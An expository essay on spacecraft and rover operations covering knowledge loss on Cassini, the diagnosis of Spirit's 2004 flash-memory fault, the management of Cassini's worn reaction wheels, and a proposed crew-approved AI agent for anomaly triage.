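On longer missions, knowledge can disappear too slowly for anyone on a single shift to notice. Marisa Cohn studied this during nine months of fieldwork in 2009 and 2010. She interviewed 30 key informants twice, attended about 200 meetings and shadowed about ten people. She also asked engineers to demonstrate their software and explain how it had changed, because this showed her how they understood one another's jobs.

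In *Dynamic Reconfiguration in Planetary Exploration*, Mazmanian, Cohn and Dourish call the project only "the Mission". They say the spacecraft left Earth in 1997, had been orbiting an outer planet since 2004 and would end its work by plunging into that planet in 2017. Cohn's *Convivial Decay* (2016) identifies the planet as Saturn, so the spacecraft must be Cassini.

The mission had just over 200 staff and lost a quarter of its funding and personnel when it entered its final phase in 2010. This made it a good time to study the effects of departures, but perhaps an unusually bad time for the mission. The accounts of individuals also need some caution, because *Lifetime Issues* (Cohn, 2017) combines several engineers into composite characters and lightly fictionalises some events.

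### Two programs that disagreed

Navigators had to adjust Cassini's path about once a week. They used software to estimate the spacecraft's position and velocity, then to design the next manoeuvre. One team member called this work "figurative", because from day to day they had only the software's estimate of where the spacecraft was.

Parts of the old navigation software dated from the 1960s. The team had adjusted numbers throughout the code as it learned more about Saturn's surroundings, so the code contained much of the team's experience. The laboratory wanted its missions to move to a shared program called MONTE, which would be easier and cheaper to maintain. The navigators first searched the old code for the numbers to enter into MONTE, but gave up because the two systems stored and processed numbers too differently for a direct translation.

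The spacecraft could not stop while the navigators learned the new program, MONTE, so they ran it alongside the old one and calculated each orbit and manoeuvre twice. They planned to do this for several months, but years later they still had not switched, because new versions of MONTE kept arriving and they did not consider it stable enough.

The programs gave different answers, and each used so many parameters that the navigators could not tell which ones caused the differences. One navigator said, "Each [solution] is correct in its own universe." The navigators also had no routine manoeuvre for comparing the programs repeatedly, because Cassini kept making flybys that nobody had attempted before.

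A second program can help a team notice a possible error, but it does not show which answer to trust. Perseverance can run its location program again when two results differ, but Cassini's navigators would have got the same two answers if they had rerun their programs. Later radio tracking could show that a prediction had been wrong, but the navigators needed the same programs to interpret the tracking. Mazmanian and colleagues do not say how large the disagreements were, but the answers the navigators acted on must have been good enough, because Cassini kept flying until its planned end.

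The change also affected people who never used the navigation software. Other teams judged proposed manoeuvres from its graphs of fuel use and trajectories, which they had learned to read over many years. MONTE's graphs looked different, and one navigator considered this the hardest part of the change. He explained that when colleagues said MONTE did not work, they meant that it did not work like the old program. Even with an accurate graph, they could have missed a problem that they would have spotted at once in the old format.

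### When Jim left

In the second case, the data and programs stayed but the person who could use them left. Jim, a tour analyst, helped scientists find opportunities in Cassini's planned path. Their charts showed roughly when the spacecraft would be in a useful position, but they called him for exact times, such as when a moon would cross the face of Saturn.

Jim turned his answers into the Tour Atlas, a set of web pages with lists of events, plots of orbits and maps of the ground the spacecraft would pass over. He produced the pages with small programs that he and other people had written in several languages. Officially, the programs were "Category D" software, meaning small personal tools that the mission did not need, but scientists had come to depend on them when choosing observations.

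When Jim moved to another project, managers asked him to put the programs in a shared store, write down how to use them and document their output. The programs broke when his colleagues moved them out of his account. Links between files stopped working, and his personal names for things were hard to interpret. Some parts had never been fully automatic, because Jim ran them by hand when they failed. After he left, a software developer, who didn't need to know what the Atlas was for, tried to work out how it ran, while a science planner was responsible for explaining its purpose.

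The team still had all the information about Cassini's path but could no longer query it quickly. In Endsley's terms, the scientists could still perceive the numbers but had more trouble understanding what they meant for observations and anticipating the next opportunity. Mazmanian and colleagues do not report that the mission missed any particular observation as a result, so the case is better evidence of how dependence on one person can stay hidden than of how much science a team loses when someone leaves.

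### Finding the hidden connections

The Tour Atlas was one of many such tools. Cohn writes that hundreds of Category D programs had accumulated, while Cohn, Mazmanian and Dourish put the number in the thousands. Nobody had a full list, which may explain the difference. The lead engineer for the ground software, whom Cohn calls Sarah, was trying to make one before she retired. Nobody was going to replace her, and managers tended to think software was finished at launch and needed little attention afterwards.

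Sarah asked each team to list its most important small programs. Before they met to discuss the lists, she moved one file from the old file-sharing system to the new one. At the meeting she asked whose work the move had affected, and everyone raised a hand. "I can't believe it touched all of us," one engineer said. The test took little effort and revealed connections that the teams could not have listed because they did not know about them.

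Knowledge of the hardware had also become scarce. Many people had left in 2001, when the mission moved from building and launching the spacecraft to using it. In *Lifetime Issues*, Cohn describes a dispute over whether short circuits in one instrument endangered the whole spacecraft. One theory came from an engineer who had flown in for the meeting. He or she had helped design and assemble it and knew how the parts should behave. The other came from an operator who had worked with it for years in flight and was seeing how the parts had changed after many years in space.

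The lead spacecraft engineer could follow both arguments because she had run tests during assembly and then stayed to lead operations. Afterwards she traced the wiring for Cohn in a binder of photographs taken before launch. Few engineers stayed on as she did, partly because the laboratory did not value operations highly as a career. When a corrupted file put Cassini into safe mode in December 2010, she realised she could no longer rely so much on her memory, so she decided to write down more procedures and prepare a younger engineer to take over some of her leadership.

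### When routine helps and when it hides change

A team can take shortcuts without losing knowledge. Paletz, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Reuse and Recycle*, report that the Spirit and Opportunity scientists cut their daily meetings from 8.5 hours to between 2 and 2.5 hours within 90 days, while keeping their output high. The figures come from Schunn, Tollinger and Vera's *What Changes When a Large Team Becomes More Expert?* (2006). Managers set the length of the formal meetings, so the drop doesn't reflect the scientists' skill alone, but the scientists could hardly have kept up their work in about a quarter of the time without becoming more efficient.

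Paletz and colleagues distinguish routine expertise from adaptive expertise. Routine expertise means solving familiar problems quickly with methods that have worked before. Adaptive expertise adds the ability to recognise when those methods need changing. For example, a planner with routine expertise might quickly reuse a drive plan that suited last week's ground, while one with adaptive expertise would also notice that the soil had changed and the plan no longer applied.

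The researchers found that both kinds of expertise increased over time, while the amount of novelty varied randomly. None of the three predicted the others. A team that is getting faster is therefore not necessarily getting better at handling change, and managers who want to know about both have to check them separately. The rover scientists improved at both, perhaps because they kept facing new problems on Mars. Earlier research suggests that people develop adaptive expertise through varied practice and in workplaces that value understanding how a system works.

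Cassini's scientists had less practice at changing their methods. For years they had copied and pasted parts of their observation designs. Then the reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft, showed signs of wear, and the scientists had to design again. Copying saved time while the hardware behaved as before, but it gave them no reason to think about the wheels.

### People who keep everyone up to date

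Chan and colleagues call staff who fill gaps in their teammates' knowledge "Corporate Knowledge Gluers". They update people who rotate between shifts or have been away. In the interviews with Curiosity and Perseverance staff, 28% of the quotations concerned this work. Gluers clear up conflicting requests, answer questions about the day's plan, pass on late news about the rover and explain what the team would give up with each option. When something goes wrong, they have to update everyone before there is time to agree on a new plan.

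After observing Perseverance's planning, Chan and colleagues added the role of "Black Box Opener", a person who explains how a particular instrument, program or algorithm works. This role becomes more important as the rover makes more of its own decisions, such as when to take a detour.

Gluers help keep what Chan and colleagues call the team's collective situation awareness accurate, but a team can become too dependent on them. If only one person can explain the navigation software, the mission is at risk when that person is on holiday. Chan and colleagues warn against relying too much on autonomy specialists, and recommend software that makes the specialists' job simpler. Jim had done similar work for Cassini's scientists, and much of what he knew was not in the tool he left behind.

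### What to write down, rehearse and overlap

Teams cannot document everything, so they should start with what a newcomer could not learn from the data, such as why the team chose a plan, which explanations it considered and what would change its mind. For software, this includes where important numbers came from, which other programs use the output and which steps someone still does by hand. Photographs of the hardware before launch are also worth keeping easy to find, since nobody can take them later.

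Before someone leaves, a successor should test the notes by doing the whole job from them while the expert watches and speaks only when asked. If Jim's colleagues had run the Atlas from another account while he was still on the team, he could have explained each failure. New rover operators already train for months and shadow experienced colleagues, but watching an expert is easier than working without one. They also need to practise with unfamiliar problems, because repeating a normal day mainly builds routine expertise.

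Covering a day with three shifts and an hour's overlap at each change takes 27 hours of staffing instead of 24, or 12.5% more. A team that cannot staff this every day should save the longest overlaps for faults, new staff and people returning from leave. When an expert leaves for good, the overlap should cover rare tasks as well as an ordinary week. On a mission like Cassini, the expert might stay through the next difficult flyby.

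Before anything fails, a team can also look for signs that it is losing knowledge. The signs below follow from the cases above, though nobody has tested how well they predict failures.

| Sign | What the team may be losing | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes one kind of question to the same person | The ability to use its data without that person | Have someone else answer the questions for a week |
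| A program runs only from its author's account | Steps and file locations that nobody has written down | Run it from a new account while the author can still help |
| Two programs disagree and people have stopped asking why | An understanding of what each program assumes | Run both on past manoeuvres whose results are known |
| Planners reuse a design that they cannot explain | The reasons for the design and the limits on its use | Ask them when it would be unsafe |

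A team can also use faults to check what it has forgotten. For each anomaly, Cassini's engineers asked whether they had learned something new about the spacecraft or something the organisation had once known and forgotten. Cohn found that faults caused by ageing often didn't fit clearly into either category. The wheels' manufacturer, for instance, had specified their working life from tests at high speed, and nobody had tested the effect of turning very slowly for years. But if the explanation for a small anomaly is in an old report, or in the memory of someone who left years ago, the team should find out what else it has forgotten before a more serious fault occurs.

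## Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Most surprises on a rover mission are small. *Anomaly Recovery and the Mars Exploration Rovers* explains that Spirit and Opportunity's operators planned daily drives, so they expected the rovers to meet terrain that the commands had not allowed for. When that happened, they would send commands for a different drive the next day. Changes in the environment, worn components and mistakes in the commands can cause anomalies that take longer to resolve. The team then has to work out what is wrong from a few measurements, possibly while the robot is running out of power.

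### From the first sign to a confirmed repair

Finding a fault involves roughly the following steps, though teams often do several at once or return to an earlier one.

| Step | What delay and thin data make harder | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a departure from the prediction | Data arrive hours late or not at all | Blaming the radio link and waiting |
| Make the robot safe | The robot may lose power before the next contact | Trying to understand the fault first |
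| Preserve the data | The robot may lose its records when it restarts | Clearing the memory to get back to work |
| List possible causes | A missing message fits many of them | Expecting one cause to explain each symptom directly |
| Find an observation that separates the causes | One test can take a whole sol | Repeating a test that cannot tell them apart |
| Reproduce the fault on a testbed | The copy lacks the robot's history and wear | Treating a clean test as proof that nothing is wrong |
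| Act | Nobody can stop a harmful command once it has arrived | Changing several things at once |
| Confirm | Silence can mean success or a new failure | Stopping as soon as the symptom disappears |

The team can notice unexpected behaviour only if it has predicted what the robot will do. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021), a study of prototype tools for spacecraft that make some of their own choices, describes operators comparing predicted with actual behaviour, as they do on conventional missions. They also compared timelines of possible outcomes side by side. A spacecraft that makes its own choices can depart from the prediction when nothing is wrong, as Perseverance does when it takes a detour.

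Making the robot safe can conflict with preserving the data, because a shutdown saves power but erases any memory that needs power to keep its contents. If the battery will be flat by morning, the team should shut the robot down and accept that loss. Otherwise, the team should copy out what it can before the shutdown.

An observation separates two causes, A and B, only if they predict different results. Probability theory gives the size of the effect:

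odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if A is true / chance if B is true)

Suppose a team thinks a badly pointed antenna is three times as likely as a software fault. It listens for a second radio, whose antenna needs no pointing, and hears nothing. If the chance of that silence is 5% with a badly pointed antenna and 75% with a software fault, the new odds of bad pointing against a software fault are 3 × 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.2, so the software fault is now five times as likely. Listening for the first antenna again would not have helped the team tell the two causes apart, because it would be silent in either case.

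### Spirit stops answering properly

On 21 January 2004, its 18th sol, Spirit had its arm at a rock called Adirondack and was about to brush the surface. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson describe what happened next. Reeves had led development of the rover's software and Neilson of its automatic fault responses, so they knew the system well but were also judging their own work.

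Spirit could reach Earth directly through a high-gain antenna, which had to point at Earth, or through a slower low-gain antenna, which needed no pointing. Its UHF radio, which also needed no pointing, sent data to the orbiters. The team could also ask for a "beep", a short signal without data, to check that the rover was receiving commands.

| Sol and Mars time | What Earth received | What the team concluded |
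|---|---|---|
| 18, 9:00 | A healthy signal that ended 14 minutes early | Bad weather at the ground station in Canberra was probably to blame |
| 18, 12:45 | The beep it had asked for | Spirit could take commands at the normal rate |
| 18, 14:00 | Nothing from the high-gain antenna | The antenna might be pointing the wrong way |
| 18, afternoon orbiter pass | Nothing from the UHF radio | Pointing could not explain the silence |
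| 19, 1:45 | 2 minutes 20 seconds of filler signal through an orbiter | Spirit had woken on time, but no data were reaching its radio |
| 19, about 14:40 | A beep, requested at the slow emergency rate | An automatic fault response had run |
| 20, 9:55 | One garbled packet | The timing and data rate matched a response to a fault in the direct radio system |
| 20, 11:50 | A full session of current measurements | Spirit had restarted many times |
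| 20, 16:23 | 73 megabits through an orbiter, with no stored data | The software could not read its stored files |

The team kept blaming the weather even after two expected beeps did not arrive. That was a reasonable first guess, but several hours passed before the engineers seriously suspected the rover. They then ran the sol's commands on their best testbeds and found nothing wrong.

The emergency rate was the most puzzling clue. Four automatic responses could have set it, and the team found a reason to doubt each:

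- A failed clock was unlikely, because Spirit had called the orbiter on time.
- The response to a long gap without commands was not due until later the next sol.
- The last measurements had shown no power shortage, and a low-power response would have added a call at 11:00, which never came.
- A fault in the direct radio system should not have silenced the separate UHF radio.

Repeated restarts could explain the silence on both radios, but a restart did not change the command rate. None of the listed explanations fitted all the observations.

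The cause combined two of the explanations. After an unexpected restart, Spirit no longer knew where its high-gain antenna was pointing. It could not aim the antenna at the next scheduled call, so it declared a radio fault and switched to the emergency rate. The pointing explanation was correct for that call, although the antenna itself was healthy.

Spirit had restarted 77 times by sol 20, mission manager Jennifer Trosper said in a briefing reported in Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004). To give the team time to intervene, the software waited 15 minutes before one restart, 15 minutes before the next and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. At three restarts every 90 minutes, 77 restarts would take about 38 hours.

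The pattern also explains why Spirit seemed to answer at random. A 30-minute session could finish only if it began in the first half of the hour-long wait, which was 30 minutes out of every 90, or one chance in three. The session at 11:50 happened to fall within the long wait. The garbled packet added to the confusion because it carried a date in 2053. Trosper said the team was alarmed until it realised the packet was corrupt.

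### Regaining control

The measurements from sol 20 also showed that Spirit was warmer than predicted and its battery charge lower, so it had probably stayed awake all night. The team commanded a shutdown, and the signal stopped on time. Fifty minutes later, the engineers requested a beep to check that the rover was asleep. A sleeping rover could not reply, but Spirit did, so it was still awake.

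The team tried to cancel Spirit's calls with the orbiters that night to save power, but Earth had already set below the rover's horizon, so the commands did not get through. The next call went ahead and returned the 73 megabits of data. The team then had the orbiters turn off their beacons so that Spirit would not try to transmit to them overnight.

The missing stored data were an important clue because Spirit kept its data files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The rover's computer had 256 megabytes of flash and 128 megabytes of ordinary working memory, which loses its contents without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*. A damaged copy of the software was unlikely to be the cause, because Spirit loaded a different copy at each restart and the trouble continued. The engineers therefore suspected the flash memory or the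 software that used it. Trosper described this as a hunch of the lead software architect, presumably Reeves, but the later paper presents it as a deduction from the missing data.

Spirit had a command for starting without its flash memory, which the engineers called "crippled mode". The rover's hardware received the command directly, without relying on the failing software. On sol 21 the team sent it repeatedly from 8:30 until 11:08. Spirit was off at first because its battery protection had cut the power before dawn, and sunlight did not restart it until 8:57. After another restart, the software ran normally with an empty file system in working memory. At 12:20 the team commanded a 24-hour shutdown and then asked for two beeps. Neither came, which was consistent with a successful shutdown, although a dead rover would also have been silent.

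Opportunity was due to land within 12 hours. The project manager, Pete Theisinger, lowered Spirit's condition from "critical" to "serious".

### Testing the explanation

Crippled mode lasted only until the power went off, so the engineers had to command it again every morning. They could work with the rover from about 9:00, when the Sun woke it, until Earth set at 15:30. During those hours, they copied what they could from the flash memory, including the recorded telemetry from sol 18, before erasing anything.

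They also kept considering other explanations. By 25 January tests had found the flash hardware healthy, but Spaceflight Now's *Bogged down software could explain Spirit's ailment* reports that separate groups were still working on two rival theories. Theisinger told reporters that "our truths are often temporary", a remark that *Spirit is "In Recovery"* (Rayl, 2004) traces to his colleague Rob Manning.

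If Spirit had too many files to manage, removing some should let it start normally. On sol 27 the team deleted a large number of old files and their folders, then started the rover with its flash memory in use. The restarts stopped, which was good evidence that the excess files had caused them. However, the earlier crashes had corrupted some of the remaining data, so the team decided to erase the flash memory completely.

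Spirit had to stay awake for nine hours to erase the memory, so it spent sol 31 charging its battery. On sol 32 the rover erased the memory in small pieces and checked both stored copies of its software after each one. It would have stopped if a command had failed or a copy had changed. The engineers took this precaution because they still slightly feared that the hardware was at fault. Science resumed on sol 33.

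### The files that took up space after deletion

To keep track of the flash files, the software built a list of them in working memory. Deleting a file freed its space in flash but not its entry in the list. The memory needed therefore depended on the past:

space for the list ≈ entry size × sum, over all folders, of the most files each folder has ever held

A folder that had once held 1,000 files still took up space for 1,000 after all but ten were deleted. Deleting the folder released the space, so the team removed folders as well as files on sol 27.

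One wrong setting on Spirit let the list grow until it used all the free working memory. A second wrong setting made the software freeze the task that requested more memory instead of denying the request. A health check detected the frozen task and restarted the computer, which rebuilt the list and ran out of memory again. The frozen task also held a lock on the file system, so Spirit could not read its stored data or shut itself down.

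NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) gives the two wrong settings as the cause. Reeves and Neilson say the root cause was how the software handled deleted files, and the settings made the consequences worse. Both explanations fit the events, but they suggest different repairs. In hindsight, Reeves and Neilson thought the correct design would have limited how much memory the list could use. They decided against adding a limit because it might have exposed other untested behaviour, and thorough testing would have delayed other improvements on a rover with a short expected life.

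Instead, an update in April removed the entries for deleted files. It also made the rover enter crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts, and stopped a locked file system from blocking shutdown. The team began deleting files within 24 hours of receiving them rather than 48, and agreed to stop all science if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

### Warnings that nobody read

Spirit had been sending measurements of its free memory since launch, and they showed the decline. But the usual analysis tools could not read their format, and only a few software engineers knew the measurements existed. Data from one rehearsal before landing showed the same trend, but the engineers did not examine them either, because they had more urgent work on a mission that went from concept to launch in three years.

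They had also learned to ignore similar drops in free memory, because the file software regularly took up working memory and then released it, which was harmless. Another drop therefore did not look suspicious. Some of the team knew that the list could keep growing and planned to investigate, but never finished. The rehearsals had not revealed the fault because they created fewer files than the real mission. Reeves and Neilson think only a test longer than 11 sols might have revealed it, and the team had no time for one.

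A team can follow a good procedure and still not find the cause of a fault, but it may still be able to work around the symptom. In 2009 Spirit began failing to save data to flash, and in October, after a fifth such failure, its project manager still did not know why, according to *Mars Rover Spirit Has Amnesia Again*. The team had resumed driving before the investigation ended, because Spirit had little power and staying put was also risky. JPL (2009) explained that if flash proved unreliable, operators could use working memory instead, provided they kept the rover awake until it had sent its data.

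### A command that changed on the way

Mazmanian and colleagues describe an anomaly on the Cassini spacecraft in a short, undated passage from their fieldwork. Engineers saw something unexpected in the telemetry and suspected a bad file, a mistake in a software update or an old bug that had only now appeared. After running tests on a simulation of the spacecraft's computers, they eventually concluded that a cosmic ray had changed a single bit of the transmission from 0 to 1, and that the spacecraft had correctly carried out the altered command.

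Spirit's engineers had to find and remove a lasting fault to stop the restarts, while Cassini's engineers only had to send new commands. Comparing the commands they sent with a record of those the spacecraft received would be a good way to tell a damaged message from a software bug. However, even a simple query takes at least three hours to answer because of the signal's round trip.

A cosmic ray leaves little evidence. A simulation can show that the altered bit would have produced the behaviour, but not what altered it. Cosmic rays are also much better known for flipping bits in computer chips than in radio beams, so the damage may have happened on board. Mazmanian and colleagues say the "cosmic ray" label gave the engineers an "organizationally satisfying resolution". Using it for every anomaly that does not recur would be risky, because a rare software bug can look exactly the same.

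### How flight controllers keep watch

Controllers of the International Space Station look for faults all day. *Visualization Was Here* (Parsons, 2025) describes how they work, based on interviews. Each controller has four to six screens, which mostly show tables, simple line graphs, coloured status lights and text logs. Parsons had expected to improve the graphics, but found that the controllers valued displays that were quick to read and stayed the same.

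Much of the time, operators keep a general eye on the screens and react when a colour changes or a value crosses a limit. They also scan the displays in a regular order for small departures from the usual pattern. Some mark danger zones on the screens with masking tape or sticky notes. Operators learn these habits from mentors and practice rather than formal training.

In *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025) report that after seeing a suspicious value, controllers often start from a hunch, then check it against procedures, diagrams, their knowledge of the system and what colleagues are seeing. The controllers never seemed to rely heavily on one data point. Baigelenov and colleagues conclude that a chart is very unlikely to mislead them into a bad decision, citing the station's more than 20 years of continuous flight.

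That record is weak evidence about diagnosis, because a team can follow a wrong explanation for hours and still save the spacecraft. Baigelenov and colleagues call their example somewhat speculative. Parsons also co-wrote that paper, and both sources draw on research with the same kind of controllers, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Checking with a colleague is still a good habit, but agreement helps most when the colleague has different information. Several of Spirit's engineers could agree that weather in Canberra explained the missing signal when they all had the same evidence. Space station controllers can ask an astronaut whether a fan sounds odd, but a rover team has to check another instrument or radio. Nobody can notice a trend that the displays don't show, such as Spirit's shrinking memory.

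### Searching past drives

Rover operators also compare a new fault with earlier ones, but the records they need are spread over several systems, and they often rely on memory to connect them. Fiorante, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with operators at JPL to build Hindsight, a program that gathers records of past drives in one place so that operators can search and compare them. They found that operators remember a drive as a whole episode, including its location, terrain and order of events, rather than as separate measurements.

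Suppose a rover stops with its wheels slipping. A database search for every drive with slip above 60% might return drives on sand, gravel and steep rock. An operator is more likely to remember a particular drive, such as the time the rover turned uphill near a row of ripples and began to sink. Hindsight is meant to turn that kind of memory into a search that colleagues can see and repeat.

Preliminary feedback from operators suggests that the program helps them connect terrain, telemetry and faults, but does not show that they find causes faster or more often. Recalling a past drive can also mislead the team if it looks like the current one but stopped for a different reason, such as sand rather than a failing motor. A search that also returns similar drives with different causes would be safer than one that returns only the closest match.

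### An AI system that gathers evidence

Astronauts travelling to Mars could wait up to 44 minutes for a reply from Earth about an urgent fault. In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) propose using an AI agent to help the crew investigate. The agent, which uses a language model, talks to the crew and suggests ways to gather more evidence, such as asking an astronaut a question or sending a robot to take a picture. Separate programs store the evidence, rank the possible causes and check whether each request is allowed.

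The agent can gather information on its own, but the crew must authorise any change to the vehicle's settings, except for safety responses approved in advance. The system's records also distinguish a reading that found nothing from a measurement that failed or is missing. Spirit's engineers had to make similar distinctions whenever they received no signal.

The researchers based their test on an actual false alarm. On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the space station indicated a possible ammonia leak, and the crew took shelter in the Russian section. Controllers traced the alarm to a faulty data unit, restarted it and found no ammonia in the air.

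In the demonstration, made-up telemetry raised a similar alarm. The agent asked the crew what they had noticed, then sent a small wheeled robot, which drove itself to a mock equipment rack. The robot took a real photograph, but its ammonia reading was simulated. The ranking program then moved a faulty instrument to the top of its list, and a crew member approved a reset of a mock component. The system kept the crew in isolation until a separate input indicated clean air.

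The complete run showed that the parts could work together. The researchers say it did not show that the system improved diagnosis or human performance. They have yet to test it with missing, late or conflicting evidence, the conditions that made Spirit's fault hard to diagnose. The run also used a wheeled robot on the ground, so it did not test whether a free-flying robot could do the job in space.

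Such a system could lead a crew to settle on the wrong cause if the right one is not on its list. In the demonstration, the program ranked three possibilities: a real leak, a faulty instrument and a harmless disturbance in the cooling system. The agent then looked for evidence to tell them apart. If the real cause had been something else, each new reading could still have raised the ranking of one of the three.

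Percentages would make this worse. Suppose the three causes start out equally likely, and the new evidence had a 4% chance of occurring under the first and a 1% chance under each of the others. If the results are scaled to add up to 100%, the first cause comes out at 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. A crew member sees a clear favourite, although the evidence was very unlikely even under that cause. Ranking causes as rivals also misleads when more than one is present. On Spirit's 19th sol, a program that ranked causes this way would have presented restarts and a radio fault as alternatives, when both had happened.

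The proposal partly protects against such mistakes by keeping the original images, so a person can check the AI's description of them, and by not letting the agent declare a problem solved without a suitable measurement. These rules would limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis more than they would help anyone find the right one. The ranking program could also include "none of these", which would rise in the ranking when every listed cause fits badly, and the crew could write down their own explanations before they see the program's.

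## Reorganising the work around damaged hardware

Engineers can't always repair a fault after finding its cause. Spirit's engineers could erase the rover's memory and send it new software, but a team on Earth can't repair a worn bearing on Mars or at Saturn.

A lasting fault can change much more than the next day's commands:

| What changes | What the team has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
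| Its picture of the robot's body | What can the robot do now? | Spirit veers to the right when one wheel drags |
| Limits and rules | What should the robot no longer do? | Cassini's reaction wheels should not turn slowly for long |
| Software | Which programs still assume healthy hardware? | Curiosity's arm has to make a movement that the drill used to make |
| Division of labour | Who needs to know about the damage, and how early? | Cassini's scientists have to consider the wheels when they design an observation |
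| Goals | Which aims are now too risky or take too long? | Spirit visits fewer targets on steep slopes |

Teams have to coordinate these changes. If engineers set a new limit but scientists hear about it only after designing their observations, the scientists have to design them again.

### Cassini's worn reaction wheels

Cassini's cameras could not swivel, so the whole spacecraft had to turn to point them. It turned by means of three reaction wheels, mounted at right angles to one another, and carried a fourth as a spare. When a motor speeds up one of these wheels, the spacecraft slowly turns the other way:

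spacecraft's turning rate = change in wheel speed × (wheel's moment of inertia / spacecraft's moment of inertia)

An object's moment of inertia is its resistance to changes in rotation. If the spacecraft's moment of inertia is 40,000 times the wheel's, speeding up the wheel by 1,000 revolutions per minute turns the spacecraft at 9 degrees per minute, so a quarter-turn takes ten minutes.

Cassini's reaction wheel trouble began on 17 December 2000, as it approached Jupiter on its way to Saturn. Apparent drag on one wheel caused the spacecraft to switch automatically to another way of controlling its orientation, according to NASA's *Resuming Use of Reaction Wheels* (2000). Managers suspended observations that needed pointing, while measurements of magnetic fields continued. Tests were encouraging, and four days later managers decided to use the wheels again. NASA's *Cassini RWA Flight Anomaly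 Due to Extended Use at Slow Speed* (2004), which seems to concern the same incident, gives the likely cause as lubricant that had dispersed after the wheel turned very slowly for a long time.

Engineers had meanwhile come to trust the software that controlled the wheels. At first they limited how much turning force it could use to overcome drag, but later they removed the limit. Then an engineer noticed unexpected spikes in the readings from one wheel, and in 2001 and 2002 the team saw signs that wheel three was unstable. *Inflight Performance of Cassini Reaction Wheel Bearing Drag in 1997-2013* (Lee and Wang, 2013) describes a condition called cage instability, in which the cage that keeps a bearing's balls apart sometimes vibrates uncontrollably and causes erratic drag. The vibration appeared and disappeared unpredictably, so a smoothly running wheel was not necessarily healthy. In 2003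 the team switched off wheel three and began using the spare.

The team now had no spare wheel, so it needed to recognise wear in the remaining wheels early. Drag could also come from outside, for example when Cassini flew through a moon's thin upper atmosphere. After enough of these flybys, engineers could recognise atmospheric drag and rule it out when they saw a spike at another time.

They also came to see the wheels as a limited resource, like fuel. NASA's *Manage Reaction Wheels as a Limited Spacecraft Resource* (2005) lists the measures that followed, including tracking each wheel's performance and limiting its use. Slow turning was particularly harmful, so counting revolutions was not enough. Tech Briefs explains that at low speed, the film of lubricant separating a bearing's moving parts stops working properly. Engineers became wary of leaving a wheel below 300 or 400 rpm for long,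 or letting it reverse direction often.

Analysts managed this with a program called the Reaction Wheel Bias Optimization Tool, or RBOT. A bias is a speed that the team gives a wheel in advance, while thrusters hold the spacecraft steady. For example, the turns for one set of observations might take a wheel from 300 rpm below its starting speed to 500 rpm above it. A wheel that started at rest would turn slowly for much of the time and pass through zero, but starting it at 1,000 rpm would keep it between 700 and 1,500 rpm.

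RBOT treats the maximum speed as a limit that no wheel may exceed, and applies a penalty that increases as a wheel slows below a threshold. In simplified form, it calculates the biases that minimise:

total penalty = sum of the penalties for each wheel's speed over the whole sequence

After the trouble with wheel three, engineers consulted the manufacturer and other specialists, then adjusted RBOT to reflect what they had learned about running the wheels at low speed. They also marked "keep out zones" in red on its graphs. Lee and Wang report that disciplined use of RBOT greatly reduced the time the wheels spent at low speed each day.

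### When the scientists had to design for the wheels

Because the worn wheels required tighter limits, analysts had to try many versions of a sequence to find an acceptable one. Their computers could not finish these runs in the time the schedule allowed. The analysts asked the scientists to rank their observations so that they could concentrate on saving the most important ones.

The ethnographers who spent nine months with the team report that this request puzzled the scientists. The scientists considered every observation top priority because each had already survived several rounds of negotiation. They also had no common scale for comparing a particle measurement with a measurement of a moon's gravity. Each instrument had its own team, and ranking the observations would have meant telling one team that its science mattered less than another's.

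The scientists asked instead for tips on designing observations that would be easy on the wheels. Planners struggled to provide any because each turn starts with the wheel speeds left by the previous one. The same turn can be harmless after one observation but bring a wheel close to zero speed after another. Planners could therefore use RBOT to evaluate a whole sequence, but could not easily use it to tell whether a single observation was good or bad for the wheels.

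Even the word "segment" caused confusion. To scientists, it meant part of an orbit, such as the hours close to a moon, while to analysts a new segment began whenever the spacecraft turned. An analyst who called a segment a problem might have meant one turn, but a scientist might have thought a whole flyby was at risk. The teams had used the word differently for years without noticing because they had never needed to discuss wheel speeds together. Now they had to agree on its meaning, and they also began to talk about "RBOT-friendly" designs and "like-minded science".

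This was threatening to scientists who had reused their pointing designs for years and now had to change them or lose the observations. Asking them to rank the science was probably a poor way to start. They can more easily say whether an observation could begin ten minutes later, or whether the spacecraft could roll while its camera stays on the target, and their answers give the analysts more designs to try.

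The workaround also put more demands on other hardware. Changing a wheel's bias used propellant and relied on thrusters that were ageing too. According to Barber in *Insider's Cassini*, the mission needed a technique called Y-bias, which shifted the wheel adjustments to different thrusters. Without it, Cassini was less likely to reach 2017 with healthy thrusters and enough propellant, but engineers could not follow the adjustments in real time when they used it.

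Engineers also prepared for another failure. *Feasibility Study of Two Cassini Reaction Wheel/Thruster Hybrid Controllers* examines how Cassini could point itself with only two wheels and four thrusters. By then, each wheel had turned more than 3.5 billion times. Stupik (2018) reports in *Mission Summary of Cassini Spacecraft Guidance and Control Hardware Health and Performance* that Cassini ended its mission using one backup wheel and the backup set of thrusters. The original wheels had exceeded their planned revolutions by more than 30%. The wheels were still working when the mission ended. The team ended it because propellant was running low and they had to protect Saturn's moons from contamination.

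The careful management probably helped, but no identical spacecraft flew without RBOT for comparison. The cage instability could have stopped recurring by itself, and the limit on revolutions may have been cautious from the start.

### Spirit learns to drive on five wheels

In June 2004, almost two years before Spirit's right front wheel failed, engineers noticed that the wheel needed up to two and a half times as much energy as usual. They tried heating the lubricant to spread it through the gears, which helped only a little. Debris, wear or a lack of lubricant could each have caused the resistance, but the engineers couldn't look inside to find out.

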